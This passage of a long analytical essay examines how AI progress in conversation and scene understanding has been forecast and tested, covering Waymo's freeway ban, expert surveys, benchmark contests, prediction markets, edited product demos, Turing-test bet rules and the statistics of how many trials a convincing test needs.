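However, part of Waymo's advantage comes from avoiding drunk, distracted and drowsy driving and from being able to keep consistently to the speed limit, rather than from perception. A system with somewhat worse perception than an alert human driver could therefore still crash less than human drivers as a group.

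An injury count also leaves out mistakes that happened to hurt no one. With more than half a million rides a week, an error that occurs on one ride in 100,000 will happen about five times a week, and most of those errors may not cause a collision. Regulators still have to consider them, because the next one could.

### Construction zones and a traffic break

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes two incidents in the San Francisco Bay Area. Three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. On Highway 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers conducting a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back traffic to keep the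 road ahead clear.

Waymo said the incidents near the Highway 101 site involved no collisions or injuries. The department complained that the cars kept driving into construction zones even after earlier corrective measures. Waymo then suspended freeway driving elsewhere too. It had allowed freeway driving in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides. The California restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

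The crash record and the ban are compatible because a fleet can be safer than human drivers on average and still have a dangerous weakness in one uncommon type of scene, like the imaginary system that fails at every set of roadworks. The Burlingame incident also shows why errors in a fleet are not independent. Cars that run the same software are likely to misjudge the same closure in the same way, whereas one human driver's mistake there does not make the next driver more likely to make one.

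Both scenes required a system to interpret objects as well as recognise them. A system that detects every cone still has to work out that the row closes the lane, and that the gap between two of the cones is for lorries delivering asphalt. In a traffic break, the patrol car is easy to recognise, but the lane beside it may be empty, so a system has to understand what the officers are trying to do to see why it shouldn't overtake.

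Still, the incidents do not prove that scene understanding failed. The software could have missed the cones, detected them but misinterpreted them, or interpreted the closure correctly and planned a bad route around it. These failures look the same from outside the car but would need different fixes.

### Lasers, maps and remote staff

Waymo's record is also hard to interpret as evidence about vision because its cars carry radar and lidar as well as cameras. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. A pulse that comes back after 200 billionths of a second has travelled 60 metres, so the object is 30 metres away. Many such measurements give the software the position and rough shape of nearby objects directly, in daylight or darkness.

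Lidar avoids two of the main weaknesses of image-based systems. It does not depend on texture, so a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark wall still stands out as a solid shape. It also measures distance directly, so a distant object cannot seem to touch a near one, as one does in the question about the falling letter T that GPT-6 Astra got wrong. The 270 million miles driven with lidar are therefore not evidence that a system could judge depth from photographs alone. Cameras are still essential, since lidar cannot detect whether a traffic light is red, but we cannot tell from the crash figures how much of the success is due to them.

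Detailed maps remove another part of the problem by giving the software a record of the lanes, kerbs and traffic lights before the car arrives. On most streets, it can then concentrate on whatever moves. When roadworks change the layout, the map may be wrong, and the car has to interpret the cones, signs and workers for itself. This is much closer to what a benchmark of scene understanding is meant to measure, so a few hundred construction zones would be more informative than millions of miles on familiar streets.

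Waymo also employs remote staff who can respond to a car's requests for help or suggest a path when the software is uncertain, although the software continues to drive. This makes the service more reliable than the car's perception alone. But the staff can help only if the car sends a request, and a system that is confident but wrong may not send one. Most of the vision-language models that Lan and colleagues tested had a similar weakness, since they never answered "unknown" even when they were given no picture.

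Engineers could measure how much the cameras contribute by replaying recorded drives without the lidar data and the map, and checking how often the software still finds which road is open. To calculate an error rate for roadworks, they would also have to count the closures that the cars handled correctly, which rarely make the news.

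## How forecasters used the two milestones, and how they fared

Forecasters have to define years in advance what will count as reaching a milestone. This was awkward for open-domain dialogue and scene understanding, since neither has an obvious point of completion. Forecasters therefore asked about narrower things, such as a bank's telephone service, a score on a dataset or a medal in a contest. Some of their forecasts were good, but people often disagreed afterwards about whether the event had happened.

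### A bank clerk, a platypus and a walk through a house

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. In May and June 2016, they asked a few dozen of these researchers, chosen at random for each of 32 tasks, when AI would be able to do the task. A task counted as feasible once a well-funded laboratory could do it within a year, even if none chose to.

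*Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016), published by AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, gives the full wording of the tasks. Three came close to holding a conversation or understanding a scene, though none was exactly that. One was to provide telephone banking as well as human operators do, "without annoying customers more than humans". This is mostly task-oriented dialogue, but it includes one-off requests that no script would cover. Another was to see a single labelled picture of a new object, such as a platypus, and then recognise platypuses in nature photographs as well as a typical person. The last was to watch a short video of a scene and build a three-dimensional model good enough to produce a realistic video from a very different angle, such as a walk through the same house by another route. A system could do this by working out where things are, without understanding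 why anything is happening.

The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the forecasts in 2023 and compared them with a repeat of the survey from summer 2022.

| Task | 2016 survey, combined forecast | 2016 survey, median answer | 2022 survey, median answer | Alexander's grade in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone banking | 8.2 years (2024) | 2022 | 2027 | Not met |
| New object from one picture | 9.4 years (2025) | 2024 | 2027 | Not met |
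| New view of a filmed scene | 11.6 years (about the start of 2028) | 2026 | 2027 | Inconsistent |

All the dates are for a 50 per cent chance. The two 2016 columns come from the same survey but differ by up to two years. Grace and colleagues asked some people when a task would reach a given probability, and others how probable it would be by a given year. They then fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Alexander took the median answer to the first kind of question, which tends to produce earlier dates. The experts' date for telephone banking therefore depends on the method of calculation.

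### Disagreements about what had happened

Another person scored the 32 tasks in February 2023 and agreed with Alexander that AI had not yet matched people at telephone banking or at learning an object from one picture. That scorer counted the video task as met. Alexander's first table also lists it as met, with a date of 2021, but the next two tables in the same article list it as not yet achieved.

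The two scorers disagreed about whether AI could write a high-school history essay that would earn a high grade. Alexander said yes. The other scorer had found only mediocre examples by the cut-off date, but accepted soon afterwards that a newly released Microsoft chatbot probably passed. People also argued about a programming task in which the system was supposed to receive only a specification and some examples. Some thought a language model should not qualify, because its training data already contained the answer.

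A few such decisions can change how accurate the experts appear. The February scorer judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had become feasible, and the experts had expected about nine. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability they gave and the outcome (1 if the task became feasible, 0 if not), was 0.21. A perfect score is zero, and answering "50 per cent" to everything would score 0.25. So the experts were roughly right about how many tasks would become feasible, but only a little better than chance at predicting which ones.

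The later surveys suggest that even this was partly luck. In 2022 the median dates for telephone banking, one-picture recognition and the video task were later by five, three and one years, respectively. If AI could do the video task in 2021, respondents in 2022 were predicting a five-year wait for something it could already do. They certainly made that mistake with poker, which a program had mastered in 2019 but which they expected AI to master in 2027. Alexander suspects that people give an answer that sounds suitable for a problem of medium difficulty, such as "six years", whatever year it is. Over the six years between surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later.

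Individual answers also varied widely. In a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), two people on the same panel estimated when telephone banking would have an even chance of being feasible, and one said 10 years while the other said 50. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the much larger 2023 round, forecast dates for the original 32 tasks had moved an average of one year earlier since 2022. None of the three tasks was among those that respondents expected to take more than ten years.

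The grades from 2023 are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. But a new scorer would still have to determine how much talking to a machine annoys customers. A bank could measure this by routing some calls to people and others to a machine, though a scorer who relies on published reports probably could not.

### Steinhardt's contest

Using benchmarks avoids most of these arguments because anyone can look up the score. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, launched a contest to predict the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a website that pays people for accurate predictions, and the prizes totaled $5,000 for each benchmark.

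| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam knowledge (MMLU), multiple choice | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Contest mathematics (MATH) | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| Recognising actions in short videos (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Recognising tiny pictures altered by an attacker (adversarial CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

A language model called Minerva scored more than 50 per cent on the mathematics dataset three years earlier than forecasters had expected, which astonished people in the field. The best score had been 6.9 per cent when the contest began, and someone had told Steinhardt's group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. Steinhardt himself had been surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50 per cent by 2025.

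Its developers published the result on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. If they had waited until July, the record at the deadline would have been about 7 per cent, and the same forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic. AI progress often comes in jumps like this, so the error in a forecast for a single day can be due to timing.

The forecasters had given ranges as well as single figures, and both text results fell outside the range they thought 90 per cent likely. If the ranges had been well calibrated and the four results independent, two or more misses would happen only about 5 per cent of the time. The results were not independent, though, because better language models raised the scores on both exams and mathematics. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range people could enter. That limit can't fully explain the misses, because Steinhardt paid a separate team of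 experienced forecasters, who had no such limit, to predict the mathematics score for 2026. They saw only about a one-in-four chance that it would exceed 50.3 per cent even by then.

### What four benchmarks can show

The contest is good evidence that, in one year, progress on written problems beat expectations and progress on resisting attacks fell short. It is weak evidence that forecasters always underestimate AI, since there were effectively only three separate results. It also did not test either milestone directly, because none of the benchmarks involved a conversation and the two visual ones required only the right label.

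Forecasters did better in the second year. By June 2023 the mathematics record was 69.6 per cent. This was at the 41st percentile of a personal forecast Steinhardt had published the previous July, so Steinhardt had expected slightly more progress. The exam result fell at the 66th percentile of the same forecast. Forecasters on the website Metaculus did about as well, while Hypermind's forecasters again set their range for exam knowledge much too low.

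The gaps between the four measures have since widened. The best models long ago passed 90 per cent on both text benchmarks, roughly the level Steinhardt used to represent an expert, and scores on these benchmarks no longer distinguish strong models from one another. The record on adversarial CIFAR-10 was still only 74 per cent in 2024. Video researchers have moved on from naming the action to harder questions, such as those in Humanity's Sixth Sense.

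People can now forecast benchmark scores fairly well, at least a year ahead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, helped analyse a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. For simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document, they expected 60 per cent and the result was 72.6. They were less accurate about AI's consequences, expecting three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the real share.

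### The "weakly general AI" question

Thousands of people have used Metaculus to predict when one system will do several things at once. Its question on "weakly general AI" has four criteria:

- Pass a typed Turing test equivalent to the one for the Loebner Prize's silver medal.
- Answer Winograd schemas, the pronoun questions that Levesque devised.
- Do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages.
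- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The Metaculus question, as quoted in Andy Matuschak's online notes, requires a "unified" system that can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem. A developer therefore can't just combine four specialised programs. Metaculus also has a harder question about "general AI", which adds expert-level questions, programming interviews and the assembly of a physical model.

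A separate Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), leaves out the exams and games and makes the conversation much harder.

| Metaculus question | Median date | Middle half of the forecast | Date of these figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 23 June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 | June 2026 |
| General AI | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 | June 2026 |
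| Long, informed, adversarial Turing test | 10 May 2029 | November 2026 to October 2033 | October 2025 |

About 1,700 people had forecast weakly general AI, 1,900 had forecast general AI, and 175 had forecast the long Turing test. None of the figures reflects the models released in autumn 2026.

The forecast date for weakly general AI has moved a great deal. According to Alexander, it started at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and rose again. It then dropped sharply in April and May 2022, when Google described a larger language model, PaLM, and DeepMind described Gato, a single network that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. ChatGPT and GPT-4, which impressed the public far more, hardly changed the date. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* records that the median was at one point as early as 18 October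 2025. By June 2026 it was more than two and a half years later, although models had improved greatly in the meantime.

### Which criteria AI has met

The most likely reason for the delay is that the remaining obstacles have little to do with conversation. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a tally posted by the business professor Ethan Mollick in February 2026, according to which GPT-4.5 had met the Turing test criterion, GPT-3 the pronoun criterion and GPT-4 the exam criterion, so only the Atari game remained.

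That tally is generous because it draws on three different models, whereas the question requires one. This may not matter much for the pronoun and exam criteria, which a current model should meet easily. But the exam criterion also requires the training data to contain fewer than ten SAT papers, and companies rarely reveal enough about their data for anyone to check.

The Turing test criterion is more doubtful. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls it the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent. Loebner judges had asked chatbots Winograd schemas to expose them, and Metaculus's administrators considered this when interpreting the standard. In the San Diego test, GPT-4.5's judges mostly made small talk. A 2026 model could probably survive a few minutes with a tougher judge, but the San Diego result does not establish that.

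A laboratory may have no reason to attempt *Montezuma's Revenge*. The survey experts expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020, but it still had not done so in 2023, probably because few people were working on it. A Metaculus date for weakly general AI is therefore partly a forecast of when someone will choose to run the test.

*None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would be dangerous or catastrophic to humanity* raises the opposite objection, that a company could fine-tune an existing language model on exam questions, pronouns and the game. The resulting single network would meet those criteria without being any more capable at other things, so the criteria would be met before general ability arrived. Both objections are sound, and together they make it hard to know what the date measures.

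### Two prices for one bet

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, has bet Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, that a machine will pass a demanding Turing test, with interviews lasting hours, by 2029. Barnett (2020) posted the bet as a question on Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and in October 2025 its 525 forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning. A small play-money market on Manifold, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, stood at 60 per cent in July 2025.

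The wording probably explains more of the gap between the figures than the three months separating them. Manifold's market pays out for Kurzweil only if the Long Now Foundation, which runs the bet, announces him as the winner, and no other Turing test counts. A trader who is sure that machines will be good enough to pass might still worry that the committee will run the test badly or too late.

The 85 per cent is also hard to reconcile with Metaculus's forecast for the long, informed, adversarial test. In the same month, that forecast had a median of May 2029, with a one-in-four chance of a date after October 2033. This implies a probability of perhaps 55 to 60 per cent by the end of 2029, close to Manifold's price. The two Metaculus questions have different rules and attracted different people, so they need not agree exactly, but a gap of 25 points between two long Turing tests suggests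 that many of the forecasters had not compared them.

The forecasts still have some value despite such inconsistencies. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple rule that extrapolates from how often something has happened before, by 1.25 points on the whole set and 0.88 points on the AI questions.

### Questions that outlived the Loebner Prize

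The Loebner Prize, which once seemed an ideal basis for a forecasting question because it had judges, rules and an annual date, held its last contest in 2019. Metaculus still opened a question two years later, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021). Only five people answered, with a median of July 2031. In March 2025 the site closed the question as "ambiguous", so no forecast was judged right or wrong.

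Another question, Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, attracted far more interest. When it closed, 791 people had made forecasts and the community gave a 60 per cent chance. In December 2024, nobody had yet decided the answer.

The weakly general AI question stayed open after the silver medal's contest ended because it accepts an equivalent of the medal. However, someone now has to judge whether a particular experiment would have satisfied the contest's organisers. The Kurzweil–Kapor bet has a named referee and a detailed procedure, so there should be little dispute about the outcome, but it depends on the referee still being there to hold the test.

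### A sceptic's scorecard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks is one of the few critics of AI forecasts who publish dated forecasts of their own. He published his on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every year since. Many take the form "no earlier than" a certain year.

For conversation, Brooks predicted an agent that keeps track of long-term context and does not easily fall into recognisable, repeated patterns. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and products in 2025. At the start of 2024, he judged that ChatGPT had achieved half of this, since it avoided repeated patterns but had no lasting memory. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded "I was too optimistic", because language models still needed something like a memory for past episodes.

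This assessment seems too strict. Brooks now requires an agent that talks as if it understands "the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations", which the 2018 prediction did not mention. Under the original wording, one could at least argue that the prediction has been met, because current models recall facts from long chats well.

The prediction closest to perception concerned a robot that can navigate almost any American home, with its clutter, narrow gaps and steps. Brooks expected no laboratory demonstration before 2026 and no affordable product before 2035. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he wrote in mid-2026 that there had still been no such demonstration, and that the "homes" in robot videos were film sets with wide, clear paths. He co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into real homes, so his opinion is informed. But the evidence concerns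 movement as much as perception, because he praises two wheeled robots for navigating well indoors and faults them for being unable to manage a step.

Overall, Brooks was right to expect slow progress in robots, and right about when the next big development in AI would come. Brooks predicted that something "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, from research already published. Brooks counts large language models as that development, but admits to having had no idea what it would be. Counting them is a little lenient, because language models are themselves a form of deep learning.

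The "no earlier than" form also makes a sceptic's record look better than it should. If an event never happens, the forecast remains correct, however badly its author misjudged the difficulty. Brooks himself says that several of the dates that still stand now look much too early. A scorecard like this can show that enthusiasts were wrong about timing, but it can't be used to predict when the event will happen.

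### Whether either milestone predicted wider progress

People forecast these abilities largely because they expected them to be informative about AI in general. There is a good case that conversation was, since the same improvements in language models that led to fluent chat also produced the 2022 jump in contest mathematics. Metaculus forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier when GPT-3, PaLM and Gato appeared, and anyone who did the same would have been better prepared for the following years than someone who regarded chatbots as toys.

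But the useful signal was the models' general improvement, which was visible years before one of them passed as human. Minerva solved half of the contest problems in June 2022, while Jones and Bergen did not report that GPT-4.5 had passed a three-party Turing test until March 2025. A forecaster who waited for that result would have learned about the wider progress after much of it had happened.

The survey answers are another reason for doubt. In 2016, researchers expected AI to handle telephone banking in about 8 years and to routinely prove publishable theorems in about 43. Even in 2023, they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but AI systems were proving famous theorems within three years. The researchers evidently expected machines, like most humans, to find everyday conversation and recognition easier than research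 mathematics, so they predicted the wrong order.

Scene understanding has so far been a weaker predictor. Models improved quickly at mathematics and programming while they still misjudged where a falling letter would land, so anyone who treated vision as a precondition for those skills was mistaken. Scene understanding may better predict progress on physical tasks. A robot carrying laundry through a stranger's house has to notice a toy on the stairs and guess that the toy's owner may come back for it, and progress in mathematics doesn't guarantee that it can.

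In the Epoch AI survey, some respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and others expected it later. Both groups predicted the 2025 benchmark results about equally well. People can therefore forecast benchmark scores well and still disagree about what those scores mean for AI progress more broadly.

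## What a convincing demonstration would require

A demonstration can persuade people who are not persuaded by a benchmark score, but only if they cannot easily explain the result away. The best-known demonstrations of conversation and vision were easy to explain away in several ways, and those weaknesses are a good guide to what a better demonstration would need.

### Recordings, still pictures and typed hints

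In May 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played an audience two recordings of Duplex, a program that makes telephone calls. In one, Duplex booked a haircut, saying "mm-hm" so naturally that the receptionist seemed not to notice she was talking to a machine. The news site Axios pointed out that neither business gave its name when answering, though businesses usually do, and Google would not say whether it had edited the recordings.

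The audience also could not tell from two good recordings how often Duplex failed. A year later, Google told the New York Times that people began about a quarter of Duplex calls and stepped in on about 15 per cent of the rest. On those figures, the program handled about 64 per cent of calls alone (0.75 × 0.85). A convincing demonstration therefore needs a stated failure rate.

In December 2023 Google released a video in which its model Gemini appeared to watch a person's hands and chat about what they were doing. BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reports that staff had used still pictures and typed prompts. Gemini seemed to identify a rubber duck from its squeak, but someone had typed that it squeaked. In a trick with a ball under one of three cups, staff told Gemini where the ball started and showed it pictures of the cups changing places. Gemini seemed to invent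 a guessing game with a map, but the prompt contained the rules and examples of right and wrong guesses.

Hints in a prompt can make a large difference. In an example from Google's own account, *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), Gemini described a picture of a fist as a person knocking on a wooden door. When it received all three hand pictures together with the hint that this was a game, it recognised rock, paper, scissors.

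Fortune (2023) reported that Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the Gemini video as "completely real", saying that the prompts and responses were genuine and that Google had only shortened parts. Her defence does not answer the complaint that viewers could not tell, without the prompts, how much Gemini had worked out for itself. A convincing demonstration would be live or a single unbroken recording, and its organisers would publish everything the system received.

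### Judges, time and a fair comparison

A live test can still mislead if the judges are unprepared. The chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled a third of its judges in conversations lasting a few minutes each. Asked how many legs a camel has, it replied "Something between 2 and 4", and it gave the same answer about an ant. The exchange appears in Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*, where the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that with more time the judges would soon have realized they were talking to a chatbot. An informed judge would deliberately ask pairs of questions like these.

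Jones and Bergen's judges also had little time, and they picked GPT-4.5 over the real person more often than not. A trader commenting on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a prediction market on a tougher test, pointed out that such judges would have done better choosing at random. With practice and feedback, the judges would probably learn to stop trusting slang and typos as signs of a human.

Organisers should also test people under the same conditions as the machine, a comparison missing from Tavus's figures for its video character. The test material should be new, so Karpathy's photograph of Obama would no longer qualify. Organisers should measure a blind baseline to catch shortcuts like those in the chest X-ray benchmark that Asadi and colleagues examined.

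Finally, the organisers have to decide beforehand what will count as success. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. In September he said that GPT-6 Astra had achieved AGI but didn't mention that standard, as Roytburg notes in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026).

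Even an exact score can depend on choices that nobody fixed in advance. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 grid games with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, and 62.7 per cent with the organisers' standard software. Both results are real, but a developer who can choose between them after testing will report the higher one.

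### The Kurzweil–Kapor rules

Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor settled many of these matters in 2002, when they bet on whether a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. A committee of three runs the test. Each man joins it or sends someone in his place, and those two choose the third member. A trial has five steps:

1. The committee picks three judges and three human foils, who compete with the machine to seem human. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation.
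2. Each judge interviews all four candidates by typed message for two hours each, making 24 hours of interviews in all.
3. The candidates try to seem human and may invent their life histories.
4. Each judge says whether each candidate is a human or a machine. The machine must convince at least two of the three judges.
5. Each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The machine's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two foils.

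The machine has to pass both the vote and the ranking. Kurzweil may call for an early test if he raises the money, but the Long Now Foundation does not have to hold more than two tests before the final one in 2029.

The rules let judges probe conversation much better than most earlier tests did. Two hours is long enough for a judge to return to an earlier subject and look for contradictions. Judges must also rank the four candidates, which limits the effect of a gullible judge who might call them all human. The rules bar people who use machine intelligence, a precaution that seemed unusual in 2002 but now stops a foil from consulting a chatbot.

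Their main weakness is the small number of judges. A machine will still win the vote in about 22 per cent of trials if each judge has only a 30 per cent chance of taking it for a human. Conversely, a machine that nobody can tell from a person will pass the ranking only 56 per cent of the time if the judges rank the candidates at random, even though ties count in its favour.

A session has at least three trials, but the rules do not specify how many the machine must pass. If one is enough, the machine with a 30 per cent chance per judge will win the vote at least once in 52 per cent of three-trial sessions. If it needs two, the figure is 12 per cent. The ranking would lower both figures, but the committee should still set the required number before anyone enters a machine. It could also run thirty trials, with new judges each time. The rules do not require judges to know how language models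 fail, so the committee would have to choose judges who do.

### Failing by being honest or too capable

A machine could also converse well and still fail the test. On Manifold, one trader argued that nobody will train an AI to lie as much as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose under a literal reading of the rules. Jones and Bergen's results are evidence against this, since GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 both played an invented person when told to. The Kurzweil–Kapor rules allow all candidates to make up their histories, and the judges know it, so the deception is closer to acting than to fraud. But a false identity is harder to keep up for two hours than for fifteen minutes, and a developer might train a model to refuse to pose as human.

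Judges might also identify a machine because it is obviously cleverer than any person. The same trader replied that Kapor had always intended the bet to test exact imitation, and that Turing had deliberately made the game unfair to machines so that a pass would leave no doubt. That is a good argument for trusting a pass, but the unfairness makes a failure hard to interpret. The committee could reduce this problem by recording why judges identified the machine, since solving an equation in a second is a very different reason from forgetting what a judge said about a sister.

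The rules can change if they prove unfair or inconsistent with Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence. Kurzweil could therefore ask to exempt a machine from having to hide its abilities, but Kapor would need to agree as long as both men are available.

### What Kapor and Kurzweil have argued

Kapor argued in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) that people learn mainly from experience, and that most of what they learn about bodies, places and feelings is tacit, meaning nobody writes it down. He thought a machine that had read a whole library would lack this knowledge, and that a smart judge "bent on exposing it" would ask about those subjects. He expected machines to manage exams and quizzes much sooner than imaginative conversation.

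The evidence so far is against the first part of this argument, since questions about human experience did little to help judges identify the machines in Jones and Bergen's games. But those games were short, and a judge with two hours to ask about such experience, such as how a particular kitchen drawer sticks and how one learns to open it, might still prove Kapor right.

Kurzweil has been careful about early claims of victory. When Goostman's organisers announced a pass in 2014, he found the chatbot lacking and predicted a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). In September 2026, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that he still held to his decades-old forecast for about 2029. In November, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quoted him as saying that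 people had already put language and purpose inside a machine. He did not mention the bet there, and having language is a much lower standard than passing the bet's interviews. Kapor wrote in 2002 that he looked forward to comparing notes in 2029.

### Watching an unfamiliar film

Marcus wanted to replace the Turing test because a machine can pass it by dodging questions. In 2014 he proposed testing whether a program could watch any television show or online video and answer questions about it, such as why Walter White, the main character in *Breaking Bad*, considered having his partner Jesse killed. The test covers both milestones in a way, since a viewer has to follow what people say as well as what they do.

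The idea has since become part of two bets. In 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by 2029. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) lists five tasks, of which AI would have to manage three: understanding films, understanding novels, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing long programs without bugs, and turning written proofs into a form that software can check. Other experts raised the stake to $500,000, but Musk had not replied when the article appeared.

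Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a different bet with Marcus in December 2024. It covers ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. Brundage has staked $20,000 and Marcus $2,000, with the money going to charity. They left out cooking so that the result would not depend on robots. In the first task, the system must watch a mainstream film it has not seen before, without reading reviews, and follow the twists, know when to laugh, summarise the plot without giving away spoilers or making things up, and explain how the characters' motives changed.

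A panel of judges with wide discretion will decide whether a task is feasible. They can count it as feasible even if no company has attempted it, provided it would take no more than about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. This avoids the problem with *Montezuma's Revenge*, which AI may fail to master only because no one tries. However, two reasonable panels could reach different verdicts.

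After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks (quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*, an online forum discussion). *2025 in AI predictions* records his earlier forecast that no single system would solve more than four by the end of 2025. His count of zero may be too strict on proofs, since OpenAI has used GPT-6 Astra to turn its Navier–Stokes proof into a form that software can check. But one proof does not satisfy the bet, which requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

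For films, the answer probably depends on how much the characters talk. A current model could very likely answer most plot questions about a talkative film from its subtitles, so the test needs its own blind baseline, the score from subtitles alone. Wordless scenes are harder, as Guo and colleagues found with silent clips. GPT-6 Astra did best on those when given up to 500 frames per clip, but 500 frames spread over a two-hour film would be only one about every 14 seconds, and a meaningful glance could easily fall between two of them.

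Testers could check whether a system can identify the funny moments in a film by comparing the moments it marks with those when a cinema audience laughed.

### How many trials are enough

If a system fails a proportion p of independent trials, its chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95 per cent confidence, testers need enough clean trials to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

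(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest n is roughly 3 ÷ p. For p = 1 in 1,000, it is exactly 2,995. If the system fails once, the testers need more trials to support the same claim.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 47,400 |

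Even 20 correct proofs out of 20, as Marcus and Brundage require, would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent. That result may be enough for a bet about what AI can do at all, but it would be a poor basis for trusting every proof.

A good system can also fail a strict test by bad luck. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the 1-in-1,000 standard, still has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. Testers should therefore plan for a few failures and decide in advance how many more trials each failure will require.

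The trials must also be independent and typical of what the system will face. A system that mistakes a film's villain for her twin will get many questions about that film wrong together, so 3,000 questions about one film amount to fewer than 3,000 independent trials.

### How alike is alike enough

Testing a claim that a machine matches people requires a different calculation, because no experiment can show that two groups are exactly equal. A finite sample always leaves room for a small difference, so testers can only show that any difference is smaller than some margin.

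Suppose judges try to tell a human from a machine, and the testers agree that the machine passes if judges would be right less than 60 per cent of the time. The machine then passes only if the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the judges' accuracy, not just the observed accuracy, is below 60 per cent. If the judges are guessing, about 210 independent games give the machine a 90 per cent chance of passing. For the same chance of passing, a threshold of 55 per cent requires about 850 games, and one of 51 per cent requires more than 21,000.

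Testers who set the limit on judges' accuracy after seeing the data can choose one to suit the result. For example, the true accuracy of Segersven and Henttonen's Finnish judges could have been as high as 68 per cent. With a limit of 70 per cent, the study would count as a pass, but with a limit of 60 per cent it would be inconclusive.

### Three tests as a worked proposal

One team could meet all these conditions within a year. The three tests in this section are a proposal that nobody has adopted, and their margins are judgement calls. For each test, the developer would name the model version, instructions, tools and spending limit beforehand and get one attempt. An outside group would run the test and publish the result whether or not the model passes.

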